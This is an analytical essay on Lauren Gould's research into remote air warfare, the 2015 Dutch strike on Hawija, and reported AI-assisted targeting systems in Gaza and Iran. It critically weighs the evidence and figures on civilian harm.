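# Lauren Gould on remote warfare and AI-assisted targeting in Gaza

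## Lauren Gould's research on air wars fought from a distance

Lauren Gould is a conflict studies scholar at Utrecht University in the Netherlands. She studies how Western and allied militaries fight wars from a distance, what those wars do to civilians, and who is held responsible for the damage. In recent years she has also written about using artificial intelligence to choose targets, including the systems that Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. She usually publishes with co-authors, mainly Jolle Demmers and Nora Stel on air war, and Marijn Hoijtink and Linde Arentze on military AI.

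Before she turned to air war, Gould wrote her 2016 doctorate on the enforcement of international criminal law in northern Uganda, where the International Criminal Court was seeking the rebel leader Joseph Kony. The United States' Africa Command joined the hunt for Kony, and in 2018 Gould and Demmers published a study describing its role as "liquid warfare". Utrecht University's list of her publications shows that she wrote mostly about courts before that study and mostly about bombs, drones and militias after it.

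Utrecht University now lists Gould as an associate professor and the leader of several research projects. One of them, Intimacies of Remote Warfare, studies the effects of distant wars on civilians abroad and on democratic control at home. Between 2020 and 2024, Gould also led a group of organisations in talks with the Dutch Ministry of Defence that ended in changes to the ministry's policy on protecting civilians. The group included Amnesty International, the Dutch peace organisation PAX, and Airwars, which counts civilian deaths from air strikes. She also sits on the board of a foundation for war reparations. Gould is therefore a party to some of the disputes she studies, which is a good reason to look at how she and her colleagues reached their findings, though not a reason to discount them.

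Another project, Realities of Algorithmic Warfare, deals with algorithmic warfare, which is the use of algorithms, including AI, to collect and sort data, choose targets or guide weapons in war. Algorithms can enter at any step of the kill chain, the military term for the process of finding and identifying a target, attacking it and assessing the result. An AI decision-support system recommends or ranks targets or actions, while a person formally makes the decision. Unlike an autonomous weapon, it does not attack on its own. A "human in the loop" is a person who must approve the system's output before anyone uses force.

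Gould's worries about such software grow out of an argument that she and Demmers made about bombing in general.

### The remote warfare paradox

Remote warfare means fighting from a distance with air strikes, drones, special forces and local partners instead of large ground deployments. In *The Remote Warfare Paradox*, Demmers and Gould (2020) examine how it affects the democracies that use it. They start from Immanuel Kant's 1795 argument that people who must fight a war and pay for it themselves will be reluctant to start one. Elected leaders have a similar motive for caution, because they lose votes when soldiers die. That motive weakens when soldiers are kept out of danger, and the danger passes to the people being bombed and to the local forces fighting on the ground. The paradox is that the public's dislike of casualties, which should keep democracies out of wars, leads them to a way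 of fighting that makes wars easier to start.

Governments can also describe such operations in terms that keep them out of political debate. In 2011 American law required President Obama to end "hostilities" in Libya after sixty days unless Congress approved them. White House lawyers argued that the bombing did not amount to hostilities, partly because no American ground troops were there to be harmed. In 2015 the Dutch parliament agreed to non-lethal aid for moderate armed groups in Syria. Three years later the newspaper *Trouw* revealed that more than 22 militias had received trucks, laptops and uniforms worth €25 million, that some had put them to lethal use, and that the Foreign Ministry knew several of the groups were abusing human rights. The ministry responded that the programme was classified.

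According to Demmers and Gould, talk of precision also helps, because a public that believes its air force kills with care will not ask about the dead. Their main example is the 2017 battle for the Syrian city of Raqqa. Soon afterwards, the US-led coalition acknowledged 23 civilian casualties. Amnesty International and Airwars then investigated for two years, on the ground and online, and built a database of more than 1,600 civilians reportedly killed, 641 of them listed by name. The coalition acknowledged 159 deaths. Its commander, Stephen Townsend, had already dismissed Airwars' claims as often unsupported by fact and challenged anyone to find a more precise air campaign in history.

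Libya is good evidence that low risk to one's own side can remove a legal check on war. Demmers and Gould themselves call their broader prediction, that democracies will fight more often, a conjecture, and they do not compare how often democracies went to war before and after drones. The Raqqa figures show that the public heard of too few deaths, which is serious, but not that voters would have stopped the campaign had they heard of more. A government that gives up air strikes may also send an army instead, or leave a group like Islamic State (ISIS) in place, and civilians die then as well. Demmers and Gould ask for parliamentary scrutiny of any intervention that inflicts physical harm, whoever runs the risk, rather than for more soldiers on the ground. The case for that scrutiny does not depend on their prediction.

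Another complaint is about the term "remote warfare", which competes with proxy, surrogate, vicarious, hybrid and grey-zone warfare, among others. Demmers and Gould themselves added "liquid" warfare. Some scholars use "remote warfare" chiefly for drones, while others include training missions and private contractors. A concept that covers both an F-16 dropping a bomb and a gift of pick-up trucks to a militia may explain neither, and it is too loose to serve as a theory of how such operations work. But the paradox depends only on the political fact that in both cases the government's own soldiers are not at risk, so the usual occasion for a debate at home never arises.

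### The bombing of Hawija

Gould has most often studied Hawija, a city in northern Iraq that ISIS held from 2014 to 2017. On the night of 2–3 June 2015, two Dutch F-16s flying for the US-led coalition used American intelligence to bomb a factory where ISIS made car bombs. The factory held tens of thousands of kilograms of homemade explosives, according to Jacobin's *The Many Casualties of Precision Warfare*, and when these exploded they wrecked much of the surrounding industrial district. The Dutch government says the attack killed at least 70 civilians, a figure repeated in the Ministry of Defence's *Brief van de minister van Defensie* (2026), a letter to parliament of 13 February. The government maintains that the attack was lawful.

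Nobody from the coalition went to interview the residents, but Gould, Demmers, and Erin Bijl and Saba Azeem of PAX did, working with an Iraqi organisation, the Al-Ghad League for Woman and Child Care. For PAX's *After the strike*, published in 2022, the team interviewed 119 victims and 40 key informants, held four focus group discussions and made field trips to the city. They looked for civilian harm in a wide sense, covering death and injury as well as lost homes, income, services, health and security.

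They counted at least 85 civilian deaths. The true number is probably higher, because the count relied on survivors who were in Hawija in 2021, and families who had fled there from other towns before the strike are hard to trace. PAX's *Summary of humanitarian needs in Hawija* (2025), a paper for the Dutch parliament that draws on the same interviews and later visits, gives the rest of the damage:

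- at least 6,000 houses and buildings and 1,200 shops damaged;
- six schools destroyed and nine more damaged;
- an electricity substation and the sewage department destroyed;
- at least 1,900 people without their livelihoods.

Of the 119 victims interviewed, 108 had lost their source of income. The researchers sought out people the strike had hurt, so this share does not represent the whole city. PAX's building count is more open to dispute. The coalition's own assessment, dated 3 June 2015, listed 136 buildings destroyed and 544 damaged, together roughly a ninth of PAX's figure. An assessment made within a day of the blast could easily miss cracked walls and broken roofs further out, but PAX does not reconcile the two numbers.

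Gould is more interested in the later effects. When a family loses its earner, a child leaves school to work, and an injury becomes a disability because the family cannot pay for treatment. One man who lost seven relatives believed that two or three would have lived if the city had had proper medical supplies. In *Investigating Remote Warfare as the Radical Undoing of Life*, Gould, Demmers and colleagues (2026) use this fieldwork to build a theory of compounding harm, in which the effects of an attack build on one another long after it. They describe remote war as an "undoing" of bodies and material life, and also of people's ability to seek redress and speak back. That last part is the least familiar and perhaps the most useful, because it treats a survivor's failure to get an answer from the attacking state as one of the war's effects.

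It is hard to tell how much of Hawija's decline the Dutch bombing caused. PAX reports that farm output around the city fell by 30 per cent, that the number of teachers dropped from 5,040 to 3,200, and that more than 46,000 people left the area in June 2015. But doctors had already fled and electricity was already short when the bombs fell, and ISIS ruled the city for two more years. Some of the decline would have happened anyway, and the published figures do not separate that part out. For Gould and her colleagues, this overlap is close to their main point, since bombing does more damage to a city already in crisis. That is a sound reason to take more care in bombing such a city, but it does not establish the Dutch air force's share of the lost harvest.

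An attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, but lawyers disagree about how much indirect harm a commander must consider. A study group of the International Law Association concluded in 2017 that indirect harm counts whenever a reasonably well-informed person could foresee it. The US Defense Department's 2016 manual excludes remote harms, partly because they are hard to predict, though each documented case weakens that justification a little.

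### Strategic ignorance

The Dutch public learned of its country's part in Hawija from NRC and NOS in October 2019, more than four years late. The government's explanations then changed under pressure. On 23 June 2015 the defence minister, Jeanine Hennis, had told parliament that there was no Dutch involvement in civilian casualties. Airwars reported that her successor, Ank Bijleveld, conceded in November 2019 that this was wrong, and that a week before Hennis spoke the ministry had received an American report that judged the claims of civilian deaths credible. Hennis said she had "probably" told the prime minister, Mark Rutte. In the debate of 27 November Rutte denied a cover-up and said he had no memory of hearing about it in June 2015. Utrecht University's *Strategic ignorance and the legitimation of remote warfare* opens its summary of Gould's research with those words. A motion of no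 confidence won 48 of 150 votes, according to Dutch News' *There was no cover up over Iraq casualties, prime minister tells MPs* (2019).

Gould and Stel (2021), in *Strategic ignorance and the legitimation of remote warfare*, read this sequence as a move from denial to secrecy to ignorance, and argue that ignorance serves officials best. Opponents can disprove a denial, and secrets eventually come out, but critics have nothing to disprove when a minister did not know or does not remember. If no inquiry is held, there are also no findings to embarrass officials. They hold that some of this ignorance was feigned and some imposed, and that it protects the next remote war as well as the last, because the belief in precise bombing goes untested.

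The word "strategic" is the weak point, because people do forget conversations and an outsider can rarely show that a lapse of memory was deliberate. Later inquiries partly support Gould and Stel. In January 2025 a commission led by Winnie Sorgdrager found that the ministry had given parliament insufficient and incorrect information. In an addendum a year later, the commission added that Hennis and senior officials had watched footage on 9 June 2015 that must have made it clear that an attack without civilian deaths was extremely unlikely. On that evidence, the claim not to have known looks very weak. Hawija was also not an isolated case. Leiden University's *Calls for transparency and accountability at Dutch Ministry of Defence* reports that Wim Voermans, a professor of constitutional law, found that the ministry misinformed parliament in 14 of 69 incidents between 2001 and 2020.

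Other findings suggest that these failures were not deliberate. The ministry had told the Sorgdrager commission that footage from the morning after the strike no longer existed, then found it in March 2025. A second commission blamed misunderstandings, staff changes and poor archiving, and found no sign that anyone had withheld the footage on purpose. A third inquiry cleared the Dutch detachment commander, who had telephoned the ministry within hours to warn of possible civilian deaths but had not mentioned them in his written report. He had filled in the form as everyone did, recording only what he or a coalition partner could establish as fact. Only one of more than 500 such forms from the first Dutch deployment mentioned suspected civilian casualties.

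That number may be the best evidence for Gould and Stel's thesis, though the thesis needs revising to fit it. Aircrews seldom see who is inside a building, so a form limited to established facts will show almost no civilian deaths, year after year, even if nobody lies. Because this ignorance comes more from routine than from deliberate strategy, appointing a new minister will not end it.

### An apology without individual payments

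The Sorgdrager commission also judged the compensation the Netherlands had offered "too little, too late", a judgment PAX welcomed. The government had paid for two community projects worth almost €4.5 million, and in May 2025 it promised about €10 million more. When PAX visited in January 2025, only a handful of the shops rebuilt with Dutch money were operating, and some already had cracked walls. On 15 January 2026, the defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, went to Hawija and apologised before about a hundred residents, but he did not offer payments to individuals.

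His successor, Dilan Yeşilgöz-Zegerius, set out the reasons in the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Brief van de minister van Defensie* (2026) of 19 May. She wrote that the attack was lawful, so the state is responsible for the consequences but not liable, and that paying now would lead victims of future lawful strikes to expect payment too. She added that after ten years it is almost impossible to establish who suffered what, or to exclude ISIS sympathisers. She also confirmed that the ministry had not looked into the files of individual victims.

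Parliament was not persuaded, and on 30 June it adopted a motion by Piri, Dobbe and Van Baarle (2026), *Gewijzigde motie van het lid Piri c.s*, asking the government to study limited payments in well-documented cases. The three members pointed to certified death certificates dated 3 June 2015 and to a compensation office in Kirkuk that assesses such claims. They also noted that the Netherlands had paid individuals before without admitting liability, in Uruzgan in Afghanistan and after a mistaken bombing in Mosul. The Dutch Ministry of Defence says Mosul was different because there was no legitimate military target there and the ministry could map the damage itself. On 13 July the minister declined to do the study. Piri, Belhirch and colleagues (2026), from seven parties, then asked the minister whether she found it hard to establish that a named man's five dead children had not been ISIS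 sympathisers.

Only the practical objection fits Gould and Stel's account. The ministry cites its lack of knowledge about victims whose files it never examined. On the legal objection, Van Dijk and De Groot (2026) argued in *Motie van de leden Diederik van Dijk en Peter de Groot* that the law of war contains no general duty to pay individuals after a lawful attack, even when the victims and their losses are well known. If they are right, better records would not by themselves oblige the state to pay anyone. Survivors have sued the Dutch state, and the minister said in her May letter that she would await the court's ruling on whether the strike was lawful.

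## The case that AI targeting speeds up killing and weakens human judgment

Gould first set out her argument about AI in April 2024, six months into Israel's war in Gaza, in an article for The Conversation written with Linde Arentze of the Realities of Algorithmic Warfare project and Marijn Hoijtink of the University of Antwerp. They argue that military AI has led to more civilian deaths in Gaza, although its supporters often present it as a way to hit the right target and spare bystanders. In their account, it has produced more targets than people can properly examine and given them a reason to stop examining. A human in the loop is then a weak safeguard, because the person approving a target has little time and little information.

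They drew mainly on two investigations by the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call. *‘A mass assassination factory’* (+972 Magazine, November 2023) relied on seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community, and *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) relied on six intelligence officers who had served in the war. The 13 officials mentioned in The Conversation seem to be these two groups combined, although some of the first group were describing earlier campaigns. All spoke anonymously, and the Israeli military denies that it uses AI to identify militants. But it announced in November 2023 that it used one of the systems to produce targets quickly. Abraham also obtained a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre described software that ranks people by their similarity to known militants.

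The same three scholars published a longer article, "Tracing Algorithmic Harm", in Critical Studies on Security in 2026, as the University of Antwerp records. It follows military AI from its design in technology companies, through programmes such as the American military's Project Maven, to its consequences for civilians, according to Intelligence Explosion's *The Algorithmic Kill Chain*, a podcast episode with Gould. This approach suits the subject because the evidence is much better for some of these stages than for others.

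### From data to strike

According to Abraham, the military trained Lavender on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software then looked for the same traits in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Officers chose a threshold, and the people above it went on a list of potential targets, which held 37,000 names at its peak. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said the number changed all the time, because officers lowered the threshold on days without enough targets. When they defined a Hamas operative more broadly, civil defence workers and police officers began to appear on the list.

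The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings to attack, including the homes of suspected militants. "Where's Daddy?" tracks listed people and alerts an officer when one seems to have entered the family home.

The process for bombing a suspected junior militant reportedly went as follows. An officer took a name from Lavender's list and checked that it belonged to a man. Someone entered the name in Where's Daddy?, and when the system sent an alert, an officer marked the house for bombing. Staff compared the expected number of civilian deaths with the limit then in force and picked a bomb, and the air force attacked. People acted at nearly every stage, so these are decision-support systems, not autonomous weapons, but Gould and her co-authors dispute how much judgment those people exercised.

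### More targets

The Conversation illustrates the increase in speed with the claim that the Gospel helped officers go from 50 targets a year to 100 in one day. In Utrecht University's *Does AI really reduce casualties in war?*, Gould gives the same numbers as the rates before and during the Gaza war. Both versions are mistaken. +972 Magazine took the figures from an interview with Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, who was talking about the May 2021 campaign. Kochavi said the army had at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza, so he was also comparing a slow year with a day of war.

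The number of targets actually attacked is a fairer measure. +972 Magazine gives totals for five campaigns, from which the daily rates follow:

| Campaign in Gaza | Days | Targets attacked | Average per day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2008–09 | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| 2012 | 8 | about 1,500 | 188 |
| 2014 | 51 | 5,266–6,231 | 103–122 |
| 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
| 2023, to 10 November | 35 | 15,000 | 429 |

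Israel attacked targets in 2023 at two to four times the earlier rates. That is a large increase, but far smaller than the jump from 50 a year to 100 a day. The 2021 figure doesn't fit a simple account in which AI speeds up attacks, since Kochavi's "machine" was already running and the daily rate was still lower than in 2008 or 2012.

A better version of the claim concerns how long a bombing campaign can last. Officers who served in 2014 and 2021 told +972 Magazine that after ten days to three weeks of attacking 100 to 200 targets a day, the air force had run out of targets of military value. In 2023 it kept bombing beyond that point. Earlier that year the official in charge of the target bank had told the Jerusalem Post that AI now let the army generate targets faster than it attacked them. If so, the software removed a shortage that used to slow the bombing down. It probably did not do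 this alone, because the air force ran short of targets in 2021, when the army was already using the software. By October 2023 the army had also decided that it could bomb any member of Hamas's military wing at home, regardless of rank.

The officers' accounts show that the army wanted a large number of targets. B. told Abraham that superiors shouted at them for more. Another source added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped. He later thought this was a serious decision for someone at his level to make. A third said that if one attack fell through, another 36,000 targets were waiting.

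### Twenty seconds and 90 per cent

The best-known figure in the argument comes from one man, B., who said he spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender, reviewed dozens a day, and added nothing except a stamp of approval. He used the time to check that the target was male, for example from the sound of a voice, because the army assumed that the armed groups had no women in their ranks.

*From Human to Data Point to a Target of Kamikaze Drones*, Utrecht University's account of a longer Dutch article by the three scholars, turns this into a general rule that officers have just 20 seconds to decide whether a computer-generated target is legitimate. B. was describing his own practice with Lavender's names, not a time limit. For the Gospel, there is only a former officer's remark that someone looks at each target but doesn't need to spend long on it. B.'s account is worse than the general rule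 in one respect, because he was only checking that the target was a man, not deciding whether the target was legitimate.

Checking 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, so ten officers could finish in less than three working days. At an hour each, the list would take 37,000 hours, or 185 hours per person for a staff of 200. Kochavi said the army's targets division had hundreds of officers and soldiers, so a serious check of every name was possible within a month or two if the army had been willing to wait and assign the staff. These rough sums suggest that the haste was a choice, and that the software allowed the army to move quickly but did not require it to.

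Officers could defend the short check because they believed the list was mostly right. Abraham reports that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the list without looking at the intelligence behind it. The Conversation makes the good point that any rate that sounds high encourages people to rely on the machine. One officer said that you might not know that the machine was right about a particular person, but you knew that "statistically it's fine".

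A 10 per cent error rate on 37,000 names means 3,700 people wrongly listed. The sample adds some uncertainty. If it contained 300 names, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the error rate is

0.10 ± 1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 300) = 0.10 ± 0.034,

or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people.

That range accounts only for random sampling error. The military has not published the size of the sample or how it chose the names. The list peaked at 37,000, and a sample taken under a stricter threshold would probably contain fewer mistakes than the full list. The checkers were also counting affiliation with Hamas, which is a looser test than membership of its armed wing. One of Abraham's sources, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the training data included civil defence workers. The number of civilians on the list could therefore be well above 3,700. None of these numbers is an estimate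 of deaths, because there is no public count of how many of the 37,000 the air force attacked.

Gould herself has become more sceptical of the 90 per cent figure. In May 2026 she told the investigative website Follow the Money that there was no verified evidence for it, according to *FTM Analysis*, Marinescu's account in the Romanian newspaper Bursa of the website's article. She added that the figure still affects how officers see their own responsibility. She is right, so her argument about trust holds even if the figure is wrong.

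The evidence lacks an error rate for people doing the same job without Lavender. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and he may have been right. But Gould and her colleagues need to show only that Lavender's mistakes went uncorrected, not that it is less accurate than such a soldier, and the testimony for this is strong. B. said most of Lavender's errors arose when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man; a check for a male voice would miss all of these errors.

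### From speed to civilian harm

The Conversation concludes that all this amounts to "more violence, not less". Total harm is the number of strikes multiplied by the average harm per strike. People who expect AI to save lives are usually thinking of the average harm per strike. But if better targeting halves that harm while the number of strikes triples, total harm rises by half. Israel's daily strike rate in late 2023 was about 3.2 times its 2021 rate, so each strike would have had to do less than a third as much harm to keep the daily total level.

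This is the most persuasive part of the case, because it holds even if the software works well. The result is not inevitable, though, as Utrecht University reports Gould asserting it is. An army could use the time it saves to check each target more carefully, or could attack no more often than before. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, examines where in the targeting process technology could either limit civilian deaths or add to them.

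In mid-2024 Utrecht University wrote that "this AI-driven war" had left 39,324 people dead and 90,830 injured. These figures cover the whole war, including attacks in which AI may have had no part, so they do not show how much of the harm came from software and how much from the rules that commanders set.

### Survival behaviour

Gould, Arentze and Hoijtink also argue that algorithmic warfare harms civilians in ways that ordinary bombing does not. People who flee their homes change address often, and they lend or give their phones to relatives. In The Conversation, the three scholars write that Lavender reportedly uses these same patterns to identify militants, so people become suspects because of what they do to survive.

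The source for this is weaker than they suggest. Abraham found the examples of changing phones, changing addresses and sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant in a 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit. The book explains how one might build a "target machine" and does not mention Lavender by name. Lavender may well use such features, but the list of features it uses is not public. Gould went further in 2026, saying, according to Marinescu, that the algorithms in Gaza were trained on these behaviours.

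Whether she is right matters because by late November 2023 the war had displaced 1.7 million people within Gaza, about three-quarters of the population. A system trained on peacetime habits that still counted changes of address would have raised the suspicion scores of most displaced people, though one retrained during the war might have learned to ignore such a common trait.

The evidence about phones is better, though it points to a slightly different danger. Abraham's sources said Lavender sometimes flagged people who were using a device that had once belonged to a Hamas operative. The system had mistaken the new owner, who had not behaved like a militant, for the previous one. The practical result for a family in Gaza is much the same, since accepting a relative's old phone could get them killed.

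Misidentification can also lead to violence other than bombing. The three scholars cite the case of the poet Mosab Abu Toha, who was reportedly arrested at a military checkpoint and tortured after facial recognition software wrongly identified him as a member of Hamas.

### Psychic imprisonment

Gould and her colleagues use the term "psychic imprisonment" for living under known surveillance without knowing which behaviour could make one a target. People can avoid a road they know is dangerous, but not a danger they can't identify. Gould says that people freeze when they suspect that a phone call, a new address or a group chat might count against them but cannot tell which of these matters.

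The Israeli military does surveil Gaza's residents. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined the military's digital tools partly through material that the military had put online, apparently by mistake, including personal data about residents. Qantara's *A new era of automated violence* describes a phone call in which an Israeli officer listed an analyst's neighbours by name and told the analyst to go door to door and warn them.

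There is much less evidence about what this does to people's minds. When Gould described "perpetual psychic imprisonment" to Utrecht University, she said she and Hoijtink would explore it further, but they had not yet done their planned fieldwork in Gaza and Ukraine. *The necropolitics of Gaza*, an article in the Torture Journal, examines whether digital surveillance in Gaza could meet the legal definition of torture, but it draws on legal texts, journalism and earlier scholarship, not new interviews.

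The idea is still plausible, but it is hard to show what AI adds. Drones and phone interception worried people in Gaza long before the public had heard of Lavender, and fear of an unknown list does not depend on whether a person or a computer wrote it. Interviews could help if they showed that residents left group chats or refused borrowed phones after reading about Lavender in April 2024. That would be good evidence that algorithmic targeting has a distinct effect, whereas a general dread of drones would not.

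### Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. In her May interview, Gould called the campaign the culmination of a process that had run from Afghanistan through Ukraine and Gaza, with 10,000 targets attacked in the first two weeks. Marinescu reports that she called the scale unprecedented.

Her figure comes to about 714 targets a day, well above the 429 in Gaza, and other counts make it believable. The Intercept (2026) reported that the two militaries hit around 4,000 targets in the first 100 hours. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck by the US military alone in 38 days. That is about 340 a day, below Israel's rate in Gaza over a similar period, but it excludes Israel's strikes on Iran.

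AI certainly had a part in this. Senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System, a decision-support program, to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons for them. That is a much plainer admission than any the Israeli military has made about Lavender. But the number of targets does not show how much AI contributed. Two powerful air forces attacking a large country with many fixed military sites would reach a high number with older methods too. In a discussion published by Lawfare, an interviewer asked the researcher Steve Feldstein whether such totals overstate AI's role.

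Gould's forecast of the harm in Iran does not depend on AI either. She told Follow the Money that nine out of ten victims of explosive weapons in urban centres are civilians, a pattern she called well known. The testimony about 20-second checks and unexamined lists concerns Israeli officers using Lavender, and it may not apply to Americans using Maven. Extending that part of the argument to Iran would require knowing how many of the targets came from Maven, how many were already on military lists before the war, and how long anyone spent looking at them.

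## Whether AI or human policy explains the civilian toll in Gaza

The Israeli military rejects Gould's account. In a reply to The Guardian, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) said it has no AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether a person is one, and that its information systems are "merely tools for analysts". It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that a name in it was not a confirmed target. The IDF (2024) later said, in a statement last updated in October 2026, that it wants better data processing, including tools such as the Gospel, to make its operations more precise and effective. It also told The Washington Post, in a report the NZ Herald republished, that the tools had if anything "minimised collateral damage".

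Defenders of military AI argue more generally that it can make attacks more precise. Noah Sylvia of RUSI thinks Israel misused its tools, but he explains how such tools could save lives. Software can sift more intelligence than tired analysts. It can attach a probability to each identification, so a commander who sets a high threshold will attack fewer people by mistake. Planning software could also show how many civilians each choice of bomb would kill, quickly enough for a commander to pick a smaller one or cancel the attack. One Israeli officer has described a live comparison in which the software was right more often than intelligence officers, though he gave no figures.

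Others blame commanders and politicians first. In +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare*, Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch said that how armies use these systems depends on human decisions, and the technology reporter Brian Merchant said that AI gives armies a rationale for more violence. Abraham, whose reporting supplied much of Gould's evidence, takes a similar view. Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* quotes him as saying that AI gave Israel the results of "carpet bombing without losing the legitimacy of a data-driven assault". On this account, people decided to bomb family homes and accept heavy civilian losses, and AI multiplied the effect. Downey (2025) adds in *The alibi of AI* that the technology helps to excuse the politicians who pursue such wars.

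### What the systems did

The best evidence against the IDF's denial that it finds targets using AI is a 2023 lecture that Abraham obtained. The speaker, identified only as Colonel Yoav, was the head of AI at Unit 8200. Davies and McKernan reported in *Intelligence Video raises doubt over IDF denial it finds targets using AI* that he told a conference at Tel Aviv University his unit had used machine learning in 2021 for "finding new terrorists". Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander* reports him saying that the system did in seconds what had once taken hundreds of investigators several weeks.

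Human Rights Watch identified the technique as positive-unlabelled learning, in which the software has examples of known militants but none of confirmed civilians, and says it involves a great deal of guesswork. That may be too harsh on a standard technique, but how often the software wrongly flags civilians is difficult to measure without confirmed civilians to test it on.

The military's denial that it uses AI to identify militants could still be true, because a person may make the final identification. Its denial that the system tries to predict who is a militant is hard to believe, because the tool ranks people by their resemblance to known militants. Yoav also said the military was still using the system in 2023, so it was not just an abandoned experiment from 2021.

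It is less certain how much the military relied on Lavender after October 2023. Human Rights Watch believes that Yoav was describing Lavender or a tool built on the same technology, and it confirmed that the military has a tool that does what Where's Daddy? reportedly does. It could not document when or where officers used the tools, or how far they combined them with other intelligence. More recently, Egozi reported in *New AI Division In IDF* that the military had created an AI division after conflicts in Gaza and Iran in which AI had a prominent part in targeting. The report confirms the general reliance on AI but does not cover Lavender.

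Elliott suggests in *Expedient or Reckless?* that both sides may be telling the truth. The military describes the tools' intended purpose, collating intelligence for analysts, while Abraham's sources describe how officers used them in the intense first weeks of the war. This is probably the best reading of the conflicting accounts, although it doesn't support the claim about prediction. The files on people attacked since October 2023 would settle the matter if they recorded each person's score, the threshold in force and any other evidence the officer had.

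### Whether officers checked the targets

Abraham's sources said the human check was little more than a rubber stamp. But the military's rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the relevant definitions, according to a statement in Dawn's *US looking at report that Israel used AI to identify bombing targets*. Elliott cites two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who say that lawyers and more senior intelligence officers then review the recommendations. Mimran says they send some back.

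Elliott doubts that the lawyers had enough time to review the targets. The air force said it struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Mimran put the number of lawyers at no more than 50, and Elliott guesses that perhaps ten were reviewing targets at any one time, which would allow about 17 minutes of a lawyer's time per target. That is far more than 20 seconds, but not long to decide whether to bomb an apartment block. Officers had probably approved some sites before the war, such as known rocket launchers, though those sites still needed a fresh estimate of the civilians nearby.

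Cox, a former military lawyer, replied to Elliott that a lawyer need not see every target and that anonymous sources may be biased or badly informed. He is right on both points. But if no lawyer looks at a target, the analyst's check matters more, and Abraham's sources describe that check as perfunctory.

There is some evidence that people caught mistakes. Officers reportedly noticed that a system had misread a list of high-school students as a list of potential militants, which could have made about 1,000 teenagers targets. Israeli officers have also described analysts who refused to trust a probability alone, until developers showed them that a respected colleague had already looked at the target. So some analysts did not defer to the machine, although this reassurance may only have persuaded them to defer to a colleague instead.

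More time would not solve the problem if the number on the screen has already shaped the officer's judgment, a concern the legal scholar Jessica Dorsey raises in *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026). The paper examines decisions about proportionality, the legal weighing of expected civilian harm against military advantage. The law gives no formula for this, so a commander has to judge each case. Software supplies an estimate of civilian deaths, and the army sets a limit. The likely result is what psychologists call anchoring, in which people stay close to the first number they see even when later information suggests a different one.

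The law also requires attackers to take every feasible step to avoid harming civilians, such as using a smaller bomb or waiting until a family has left. According to Dorsey, proportionality concerns only the harm that remains after those steps. An officer who sees an estimate of 12 deaths and a limit of 20 may approve the attack without asking whether the 12 could be spared.

This account of how a careful officer could go wrong is convincing, but it is not a finding about Israeli officers. Dorsey relies on legal reasoning and research into other kinds of work, including a medical study in which doctors who used AI became worse at detecting cancer. She traces the reliance on numbers back to the Vietnam War and notes that the United States used fixed casualty thresholds long before the current AI systems. A casualty limit of 20 written on paper could anchor an officer's judgment just as strongly.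 AI makes the problem worse mainly by producing estimates faster and making them look more exact than they are.

The estimates are in dispute. Sylvia sees no reason to doubt them, given how closely Israel watches Gaza. But the online military data that Human Rights Watch examined appeared to come from systems for tracking evacuation and projecting civilian harm, and its population figures matched a ten-year-old census. The military also reportedly tracked evacuation through mobile phones when Gaza had almost no electricity to charge them, so a house could have appeared empty because the family's phone was dead. Human Rights Watch could not confirm how the military used the data, but if officers used it in strike decisions, they could have exceeded their own limits without knowing it.

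Logs would show whether the review was real if they recorded how long officers had each file open, what they read and how many targets they rejected. Independent investigators could then recheck a random sample of approved targets. To test for anchoring, researchers could give officers cases that are identical except for the initial estimate and compare their decisions.

### The 83 per cent figure

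In August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and The Guardian, reported on a classified Israeli list of 47,653 people whom military intelligence considered active militants. By May 2025 the military believed it had killed about 8,900 of them, counting 7,330 deaths as certain and 1,570 as probable. Gaza's Health Ministry had by then counted about 53,000 dead. The reporters treated everyone not among the 8,900 as a civilian:

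1 − 8,900 / 53,000 = 0.83.

Israeli officials have given much higher numbers of dead militants at various times. The table applies each of them to the same 53,000 deaths.

| Count of militants killed | Number | Implied civilian share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Database, certain deaths only | 7,330 | 86% |
| Database, certain and probable | 8,900 | 83% |
| Army statement, August 2024 | 17,000 | 68% |
| Chief of staff, January 2025 | 20,000 | 62% |
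| Military sources, June 2025 | 23,000 | 57% |

The database is a better source than the higher totals because it links a specific piece of intelligence to each militant whose death the military considers certain. Intelligence sources said the higher totals probably came from commanders' reports. One battalion in Rafah recorded about 100 people it had killed as terrorists, but an officer who served in it said all but two were unarmed.

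But the headline's "at least" is too strong, because the database leaves out fighters whom the military could not name and people who fought without belonging to either group. If 4,350 of the dead were such people, the civilian share would be 75 per cent. The Health Ministry may also have missed tens of thousands of deaths, which could raise the share again. The military did not dispute the figures when the reporters first asked, but three weeks later it called them incorrect without saying why. Matching the names in the database against those of the dead would remove much of the doubt.

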